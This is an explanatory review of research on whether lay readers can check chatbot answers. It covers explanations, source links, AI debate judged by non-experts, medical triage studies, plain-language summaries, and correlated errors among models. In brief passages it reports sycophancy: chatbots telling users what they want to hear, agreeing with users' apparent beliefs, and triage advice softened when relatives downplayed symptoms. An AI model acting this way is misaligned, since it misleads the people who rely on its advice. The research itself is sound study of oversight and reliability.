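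Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and ten points less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants opened a link for only 27.9% of the wrong answers shown with sources but no explanation, so the drop probably came from a large change among the minority who clicked. If the links had no effect on people who ignored them, those who clicked must have become about 36 points less likely to accept a wrong answer.

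Adding an explanation removed most of this benefit, perhaps because readers felt no need to look further. Without links, an explanation reduced the share of readers who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%. The links in this experiment were better than many that chatbots supply, because the researchers had checked that the pages were real and relevant and found them mostly accurate.

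Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. An answer might claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then give populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, so the questions that had them may have differed from the rest in other ways. Kim and colleagues warn that readers may miss a contradiction in a long answer that requires specialist knowledge, as dense technical answers often do.

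### When readers know the model is usually right

In most of these experiments, the answers were wrong far more often than users would expect from a good chatbot. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on three of the four. All participants could question the model freely, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

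People scored 55% before talking to the model. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. The planned tests found no significant benefit from the arguments, and always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%, higher than either group. The arguments did make people more cautious. After the conversation, those who had read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to the model's answer, on average, while the others multiplied theirs by about five.

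That caution helped when the model was wrong, as participants who had read both sides were significantly more accurate in those cases. Recchia and colleagues saw no matching loss of accuracy when the model was right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Palod and colleagues similarly found that people accepted wrong answers less often when given arguments on both sides.

Some readers caught errors by questioning the model. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations after which a participant answered correctly even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictory statements, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. A newer model that contradicts itself less, even when it is wrong, would give readers fewer chances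 to catch errors this way.

The second study gave people much more time and money. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each on the web, for about 20 minutes a question. The freelancers first read GPT-4's answer to each question, and 75% of these answers were right. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. For the wrong answers, experts judged that at least one point on each list was likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

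The lists did not help. People with them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer. Participants also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. They opened far more sources than ordinary users do, but still had to judge what a legal rule or a surgical text implied for the question. Finding a relevant page does little to make an answer easier to check if the reader can't interpret the page.

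### Debate before a non-expert judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a more demanding form of two-sided argument, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Early studies of debate had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024,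 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues, who used weaker models as judges, found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Newer experiments test whether debate can correct people who begin with a mistaken belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while a single adviser who was right half the time lowered it by 1.3%.

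Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. In one, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or had only supported exploratory research. About half of all participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three turns each, at most 100 words a turn, and each participant judged one debate.

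Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate on the question they were answering, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who heard from a single adviser. The 16-point rise looks large partly because the debate group started so low. Another group, which answered a related question after its debate, finished at almost the same level, but its rise from 50.6% to 58.4% was not statistically significant. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so most of the participants' uncertainty remained.

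In the study by Carro and colleagues, more confident readers were more often right. People who had read a debate on their own question gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, by contrast, doing research made people more confident in wrong answers too. This may be because a debate shows the reader an objection, whereas someone searching alone can stop at the first page that supports the model's answer. That explanation is a guess, since the studies also used different questions and models.

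Groups did better than individuals. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further gain. A patient using a chatbot at home could read a debate but would usually have no other people's verdicts to combine with their own.

Comparing debate with a single adviser is also a weak test, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, simply accepting the model's answers gave 75% accuracy. Debate can therefore beat the single adviser and still be less accurate than trusting a good chatbot. An experiment comparing debate with a chatbot's ordinary answers, at the chatbot's actual error rate, would be more useful for lay users.

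### Why the results differ

Aids work best when the reader has something to check and the ability to check it. A person can check a place name against a paragraph after reading it once, but checking an integral requires knowledge of calculus, which a clearer explanation doesn't supply. Fok and Weld cite psychological research on groups, which found that members who cannot solve a problem must still know enough to recognise someone else's correct solution. Many lay users of technical answers lack that knowledge, which may be why two-sided arguments helped only modestly in these experiments.

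Readers who hold a false belief can gain a lot from hearing it challenged, but those who already know the answer need no aid, and a good objection may even mislead them. An aid's average effect can therefore be small even when it helps some readers considerably.

The error rate changes the results even if readers behave in exactly the same way. Suppose an aid changes the share of right answers accepted by Δr and the share of wrong answers accepted by Δw. If a share e of the answers is wrong, accuracy changes by

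(1 − e)Δr − eΔw.

Irons and colleagues found that readers given AI explanations accepted right answers about 7 percentage points more often than readers given the full article, and wrong answers about 33 points more often. Because 30% of the answers in the study were wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy by about 5 points. The same behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 5 points if only 5% of the answers had been wrong, and left it unchanged if about 18% had been. Researchers who tested the same explanations at different error rates could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

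Accuracy gives equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one. If 5 answers in 100 were wrong, readers with the full article would accept about one of the wrong answers and reject about nine of the right ones. Readers with AI explanations would accept three wrong answers and reject two right ones. The full article is therefore the better aid when acting on a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is likely for the dose of a medicine and unlikely for a pub quiz. These figures are only a guide, because readers who rarely meet an error may check less.

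## Can readers put a correct technical answer in context?

Suppose a reader finds the trial behind the answer about the invented heart drug and confirms every figure, including the 30% reduction in the composite endpoint. The reader still can't tell whether the drug is worth taking, because a 30% reduction is a small benefit if the risk was already small.

### One true figure, two different benefits

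The answer leaves out the baseline risk, which is the share of patients who would have an event without the drug over some period. If that risk is p, and the risk with the drug is r times as high, the drug lowers the risk by

p × (1 − r).

Doctors call this difference the absolute risk reduction. One divided by it is the number needed to treat, which is how many people, on average, have to take the drug for that period to prevent one event.

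The 0.70 in the answer is a hazard ratio, but we can use it as r because the risks are low. At a baseline risk of 2%, the ratio of risks would be 0.702.

The table applies the answer to two invented groups of patients. Its last two rows use the ends of the confidence interval.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 1,000 people without the drug | 20 | 2 |
| Events per 1,000 people with the drug | 14 | 1.4 |
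| Events prevented per 1,000 people | 6 | 0.6 |
| Number needed to treat | about 167 | about 1,667 |
| The same, if the true reduction is 48% | about 104 | about 1,042 |
| The same, if the true reduction is 6% | about 833 | about 8,333 |

If the drug reduces risk by the same proportion in everyone, the chatbot could give people in both groups the same true sentence, but the right decision may differ. Suppose the drug also causes serious bleeding in an extra 3 people per 1,000, whatever their risk of heart disease. For every 1,000 people treated, it prevents 6 events in the higher-risk group but fewer than one in the lower-risk group. A lower-risk person who dreads a bleed about as much as a heart attack should therefore refuse it.

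Readers also need to know what length of time the figures cover. If the 20 events per 1,000 occur over ten years, 167 people have to take the drug for ten years to prevent one event.

Even with a baseline risk and a period, the reader needs answers to several other questions:

- Who took part in the trial? If all the patients had already had a heart attack, the result may not apply to a healthy 45-year-old.
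- What did the researchers compare the drug with? A drug that beats a placebo may be no better than the cheaper one that most patients already take.
- How certain is the finding? A number needed to treat anywhere between 104 and 833 leaves a lot open, even for the higher-risk group.
- Do other trials agree? One favourable trial means less if four others found nothing.
- Does the result fit the reader's own case? Kidney disease, pregnancy or another medicine could rule the drug out, however good the trial was.

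### People and chatbots on the same medical cases

Whether a result fits the reader's case depends on facts the reader has and the chatbot may lack. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real health conversations from four countries, including India and Nigeria. Its researchers scored each reply twice, once alone and once against what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, because advice that is harmless for one person can be dangerous for another. The share of high-risk replies rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise doesn't prove that the advice got worse, because people may have brought harder or more personal questions to the later models.

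Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written cases each. The cases described a patient's symptoms, medical history and daily life. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the cases and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain each case.

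Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition comes up in a participant's chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
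| Model alone chooses the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, but the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action.

Part of the knowledge was lost when the models had to rely on what participants typed, as the first two rows of the table show. Models given the whole case mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but in the chats this fell to 69%. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user added symptoms later in only seven of those.

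More was lost between the chatbot's reply and the participant's final answer. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could hardly tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. Their lists were also shorter, and so less likely to include a relevant condition, which accounts for some of the loss.

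In one pair of conversations, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, and neither could have known that their choice of adjective mattered. According to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, one wrote of the "worst headache ever" and the chatbot correctly sent them to hospital. The other wrote of a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room.

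Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between what a patient first says and what an adviser needs to know. It cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with their final diagnosis in 66 cases. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), some chatbot users recalled what clinicians usually ask, such as when a symptom began, how often it appeared and how severe it felt, and used those questions as a checklist for their messages. This is sensible, though it works less well for an illness the user has not had before than for a familiar one.

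Participants in the experiment asked about made-up patients, and people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health, as the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh points out in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. Someone in real pain can also report things that no written case contains. OpenAI told CNA that its current models answer health questions significantly better than the one in the study, which it has withdrawn. More medical knowledge alone would not have helped participants much with naming conditions, because the old models already named a relevant one about 95% of the time when they had the facts. To help with that, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make clearer which of its suggestions mattered. The models had more room to improve in advising what to do, which they got right only 56.3% of the time on their own.

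### Tests of newer models

Most later tests leave out the lay user. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in 52% of the emergencies it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the case mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, as a frightened patient's family might, the odds that the advice changed in borderline cases were 11.7 times as high, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

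Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that this test resembled an exam. The tool had to choose one of four lettered options and could not ask clarifying questions, whereas a person at home would describe the problem in their own words and could answer questions. The objection is fair, but an exam format can also overstate how well a tool would do in ordinary use. Bean and colleagues' models did far better with a complete written case than with the messages people sent.

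Simulated patients make it easier to test whether models ask useful questions. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had resident physicians and language models question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed fewer exchanges. But a simulated patient is a poor substitute for a person. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different cases than people did.

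None of these tests shows whether people make better decisions with a current chatbot than with a search engine. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology, should help answer that. The trial, completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, compares help from a language model with an ordinary web search. No results appear to be public yet.

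### Do readers understand AI-written plain-language summaries?

A lay user who can't follow an answer will often ask for a simpler one. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, tested whether people understand such simplified text. The researchers took 50 biomedical abstracts that already had plain-language summaries written by people, and had GPT-4 write six more for each, using prompts that stressed different qualities, such as simplicity or faithfulness. The 150 online participants, none of whom had medical training, rated the summaries, answered three multiple-choice questions about each study's motivation, methods and results, and wrote down what they remembered.

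Participants rated GPT-4's summaries about as highly as the human-written ones, but answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written ones. Recall did not differ significantly. GPT-4's summaries scored as easier to read on three standard readability formulas, so a developer who relied on either the formulas or readers' ratings would have missed the gap in correct answers. Summaries from the prompt that asked for simplicity received the lowest simplicity ratings.

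Guo and colleagues also found that readers understood a summary better when they thought it gave useful background, such as definitions and examples. They take this as evidence that background helps. It may, but readers who understood a summary for other reasons could also have rated its background more generously. Adding background to some summaries at random would be a firmer test.

An experiment by the communication researcher David Markowitz seems to show the opposite. According to PsyPost, 250 people read AI-written and human-written summaries of the same scientific papers, answered a question about each and restated the findings in their own words. They understood the papers better after reading GPT-4's summaries. However, the human summaries came from the journal *PNAS*, and Neuroscience News reports that they were more complex than GPT-4's. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people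 deliberately writing for a lay audience. Together, the experiments suggest that an AI-written summary is a good replacement for technical prose but a worse one for careful popular writing. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

Readers' own impressions are a poor guide to whether they can put a technical answer in context. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions worded as a patient might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the systems in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more complete and accurate. The sample is tiny, but this result is plausible because every qualification and extra figure gives the reader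 more to work through.

### The easiness effect

Simplifying a text changes how much people believe it, as well as how well they understand it. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which laypeople read arguments for causal medical claims. One version contained many technical terms, and the other replaced them with familiar words. Readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more, felt surer of their judgment and had less desire to consult an expert. Both versions dealt with the same complicated issue, so judging either one reliably required expertise.

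Psychologists call this the easiness effect. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews a decade of experiments on it and tests whether it also occurs with animated videos. The 179 participants watched summaries of studies in either plain or scientific language, and half of them first saw a video warning them about the effect. According to the University of Cologne, those who watched the plain versions understood the studies better, found them more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them, and the warning made no difference to these results.

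Some of the confidence readers gain from simpler wording is justified, because a reader who understands a sentence can better judge whether it matters to them. But replacing "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack" adds no evidence, so a reader who becomes surer that the claim is true has been swayed by the wording. Simplifying helps readers interpret a claim, but it makes them less cautious when they treat understanding the claim as a reason to believe it or to skip expert advice they need.

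AI systems may produce a similar effect even without a large gain in clarity. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 hospital patients in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon compared answers about the risks of scans without knowing who had written them. They rated ChatGPT-3.5's answers higher than those of official institutions, by 0.27 points for comprehensibility and 0.65 points for trust on seven-point scales. Experts had previously judged the two sources about equally good, so the extra trust probably did not come from better information.

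Plain wording can also reduce trust. In *Easiness versus scientificness*, Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues describe an opposite "scientificness effect", in which readers trust a summary less because it avoids jargon and gives only the core findings. Which effect is stronger may depend on the reader and the text.

A simpler answer doesn't have to drop its limits. Here are two plain versions of the invented answer, the second with some further invented details:

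> The drug prevents almost a third of heart attacks and strokes.

> Out of every 1,000 people without the drug, 20 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 14 out of every 1,000 with it. The real difference could be much smaller. Almost everyone in the trial had already had a heart attack.

Both avoid jargon, but only the second gives a healthy reader a reason to doubt that the result applies to them. The second may also seem less convincing. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* reports experiments in which the more laypeople recognised a finding as tentative, the less credible they found the text.

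### Formats that supply the missing context

Patients can get the relevant numbers from a facts box, a short table that shows what happens to equal numbers of people with and without a treatment. Here is one for the heart drug, again with invented figures:

| Out of 1,000 people over five years | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or death from heart disease | 20 | 14 |
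| Death from any cause | 9 | 9 |
| Serious bleeding | 1 | 4 |

A reader can see from this table, without calculating any percentages, that the drug has a small benefit, did not reduce deaths overall and has a downside. The table does not show how certain the figures are or whether the reader resembles the people in the trial, so that information has to go beside it.

Chatbots have not supplied much of this context unless asked. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, asked 300 people to find out about breast or prostate cancer screening from ChatGPT, Gemini or Mistral's Le Chat. Participants sent about three questions each, typically seven words long. Raters scored the replies on two checklists, whose items included benefits and harms in numbers, the group of people those numbers described, and the quality of the evidence.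 When participants had no help, the replies earned 17% of the possible points on one checklist and 13% on the other.

The task lowered these scores because participants asked about screening in general, so the replies covered several tests and gave less information about the benefits and harms of each. Even when the researchers wrote the questions themselves, using terms such as "absolute effect", ChatGPT and Gemini earned less than half the points.

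Asking for an absolute effect or the quality of the studies drew much better replies than asking about "the advantage" of a test. But a lay user has to know that absolute effects exist to ask for one.

Rebitschek and colleagues showed half of their participants a one-line rule before they began. Under this rule, OARS, participants were to find out their Options, the Advantages and Risks of each, and how likely ("Steady") these were. It improved the replies in all three chatbots, but it accounted for only 4% to 5% of the variation in scores, and the replies remained well below the standard. A developer could put the same rule into the chatbot's instructions, where it would also help people who ignore advice on how to ask. The researchers warn that full automation might leave users less involved in their decisions.

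They tested models from 2024, and newer ones may give more information without being asked. Their raters judged only the replies, so the experiment can't show whether people who received better replies understood their risks better, and Guo and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume they did.

Many medical texts describe risks with words such as "rare" or "common" instead of numbers. In the European Union's scheme for medicines, a "common" side effect occurs in at least 1 in 100 people but fewer than 1 in 10, and a "rare" one in at least 1 in 10,000 but fewer than 1 in 1,000. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) point out in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* that patients interpret these words in widely varying ways that differ from the official definitions. They suspected that chatbots would use the words as laypeople do, because they learned from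 ordinary writing. If so, a patient who asks a chatbot what "rare" means in an official leaflet could get the wrong risk.

Writing the number beside the word avoids this. "Uncommon (about 2 in 1,000 people over five years)" has the same meaning when a regulator or chatbot writes it and when a patient reads it. It also gives the patient a baseline for working out what a claim like "cuts the risk by 30%" means.

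## Can a reader rely on experts or on a second AI system instead?

A reader who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge its source. People do this constantly with human experts. Most patients believe their medicine works without having read any trials. Philosophers have long debated when such belief is rational, and some now apply the same arguments to AI systems.

### Believing without seeing the evidence

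In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that it is often rational to believe something on another person's authority. Suppose a cardiologist has good reasons to believe that a drug prevents heart attacks, and a patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has such reasons. The patient then has good reasons to believe that the drug works, even if they couldn't understand the trial report. The patient's evidence, such as the cardiologist's years of training, is about the cardiologist and adds nothing to the case for the drug.

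Hardwig's main argument is that refusing to rely on experts would be worse. Nobody has the time or ability to examine the evidence for everything they believe. If a belief were rational only when the believer had examined the evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with crude, untested beliefs. Scientists also depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number in it.

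He allows, however, that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is covering for colleagues or has a stake in the outcome. When experts disagree, a layperson may have no rational way to choose between them except by asking other experts whom to believe.

Hardwig's chain of authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may rely on a doctor who relies on a guideline, but somebody must have run the trial behind that guideline. If a chatbot invents a trial, nobody has the evidence. Even when the trial is real, the reader needs some reason to think the chatbot reported it correctly.

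Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system with a good record is an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high accuracy amounts to genuine expertise, while Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert. The label matters less to a lay user than the evidence they would need to trust the system. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that language models can be credible experts under limited conditions, but that nobody is justified in believing something merely because it appears in a model's output. On that view, the reader needs positive evidence that the system is reliable on the subject.

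### Five kinds of evidence about a source

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thinks Hardwig makes the layperson's trust in experts look blind. He asks what evidence a novice could use when two experts disagree, and lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that in a serious dispute, a novice can't apply any of these without some of the expertise they lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people face a similar choice when two AI systems disagree, and proposes reasoning about the systems as if they were human witnesses. This comparison is useful, but several of Goldman's kinds of evidence change when the witness is a language model.

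Novices usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks they can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, in which case the first probably knows more. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a coached witness can produce them. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack debating skill, as in disputes over climate change. When an AI system replies smoothly, that is almost no evidence that it is right. An unanswered objection is better evidence of which side is right, although having two models argue opposite sides has helped readers only modestly.

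Credentials show that established experts have judged someone competent. Levy objects that readers must then choose which judges to trust, which is the same problem again, and that people on both sides of lasting disputes have excellent credentials. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a score on a test or a public ranking, and sometimes the answers are graded by another model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used each model's answers as the answer key for others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because shared mistakes were marked as correct. A score is therefore more trustworthy if people established the right answers.

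Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those funded by drug companies. Levy replies that each side in a dispute accuses the other of bias, and that a novice can't tell whose bias is worse. DuVall gives the commercial interests of the companies that own language models as a reason for caution. Comparing chatbots from two companies won't expose a bias that both companies have reason to build in, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

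Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner can see whether a repair worked.

Levy's example of a mechanic shows how little such successes may prove. If new brake pads work well, the customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Medical advice can be even harder to judge by its results. In the higher-risk group for the invented heart drug, 980 people in 1,000 would have no event even without treatment, so a patient who takes the drug and stays well learns almost nothing about whether the advice was good.

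Track records are still the evidence that carries over best from experts to AI systems. Researchers can test a chatbot on a thousand questions with known answers and publish the results, whereas a juror can't test an expert witness this way.

Levy concludes more broadly that Goldman's criteria let people extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, but can't help people who have no trusted source to start from. Published test results have the same limit, because a reader has to trust whoever wrote and marked the test. The problem is most serious in public controversies, where organised campaigns imitate expertise. Someone asking a chatbot about a prescription or a tenancy agreement can often start from a hospital, university or advice service they have good reason to trust.

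### What agreement adds

Asking a second chatbot is the easiest way to seek agreement. Goldman explains why agreement may be weak evidence with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but even a thousand followers add no evidence to his word, because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong.

He puts this in terms of probability. Suppose system X states a claim and system Y agrees. The odds that the claim is true, as opposed to false, become

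prior odds × P(X states it | true) / P(X states it | false) × P(Y agrees | X states it, true) / P(Y agrees | X states it, false).

The last fraction is what the second opinion contributes. It is above 1 only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

If a yes-or-no question has even prior odds and the first system is right 80% of the time, its answer alone gives odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, in favor of that answer. The table shows the odds when a second system agrees. All the figures are illustrative.

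| Second system | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Odds after agreement | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Independent of the first | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Shares many of its errors | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Each of these second systems is right 80% of the time, so a reader who knew only their accuracy could not tell which one's agreement was the strongest evidence that an answer is correct.

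Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If the second system disagrees, the odds that the first answer is right fall to even, and the reader knows to look further. This is true whether the second system is independent or shares many of the first one's errors. But the independent system disagrees with 80% of the first one's wrong answers, while the system with shared errors disagrees with only 40%.

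The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. He thought a second opinion adds evidence if the second expert reached it independently, for example through another experiment, or examined the first expert's reasons critically enough to have rejected them if they were bad. Levy adds that scientists have to rely on one another to some extent, and that outsiders can't easily tell when they do so too much.

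Researchers can measure this more easily for AI systems than for people, because they can give many models the same questions and compare the mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues studied correlated errors in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public rankings. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one ranking, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13%. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

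Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who picks the two best chatbots may therefore get two that fail on the same questions.

Comparing models' shared errors with random guessing can overstate how related the models are, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and even unrelated models might choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. The correction helps researchers study why models fail together, but it doesn't help a reader, who is misled just as badly when two chatbots agree on a wrong answer because it was tempting.

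Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 pairs from one test set, the models' choices matched the reference labels 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed together.

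The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three models with a correlation of 0.56 come to about 1.4 independent ones. This number measures lost information, and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

As a rough calculation, suppose two such models are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, an answer they agreed on would be right over 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, one model is also wrong in about 60% of the cases where the other is wrong, and an answer they agree on is right only about 95% of the time.

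Majority votes helped little. The three models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time on this test set, about one percentage point above their average. On 300 pairs about the safety of responses, they were right about 71% of the time individually and 68% by majority vote. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, because errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones, but they made many more errors overall. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models still gave a less accurate vote than using only GPT, Claude and Grok.

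These models were comparing responses, not answering a patient's question, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem when models answered legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but a lay user who saw all 15 answers would have had no way to tell which to believe.

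Asking the same chatbot again provides even weaker evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which students put hard science questions to older OpenAI models 50 times each. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly less often than across all cases (52%). Agreement was more informative for a smaller model told to reason step by step, but its majority answer was still wrong in 28% of the cases with strong agreement.

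Different AI models can also make similar errors when they estimate numbers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of two estimates correlated at 0.91 when they came from the same small model and at 0.59 when they came from different ones. At a correlation of 0.59, 30 estimates carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Averaging several chatbots' guesses will therefore give a reader a steadier number, but that number may still be far from the truth.

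### What a second model, an accuracy record and a specialist each offer

A second model costs almost nothing to consult and is useful mainly because it may disagree with the first. If two chatbots give different doses for a medicine, a reader who knows no pharmacology can tell that at least one is wrong. If they agree, the reader should be only slightly more confident. Unlike a proof checker, which applies fixed rules to every step, a second language model can repeat the first one's mistake. It may also help to ask the second chatbot without showing it the first answer, since models tend to agree with what users seem to believe.

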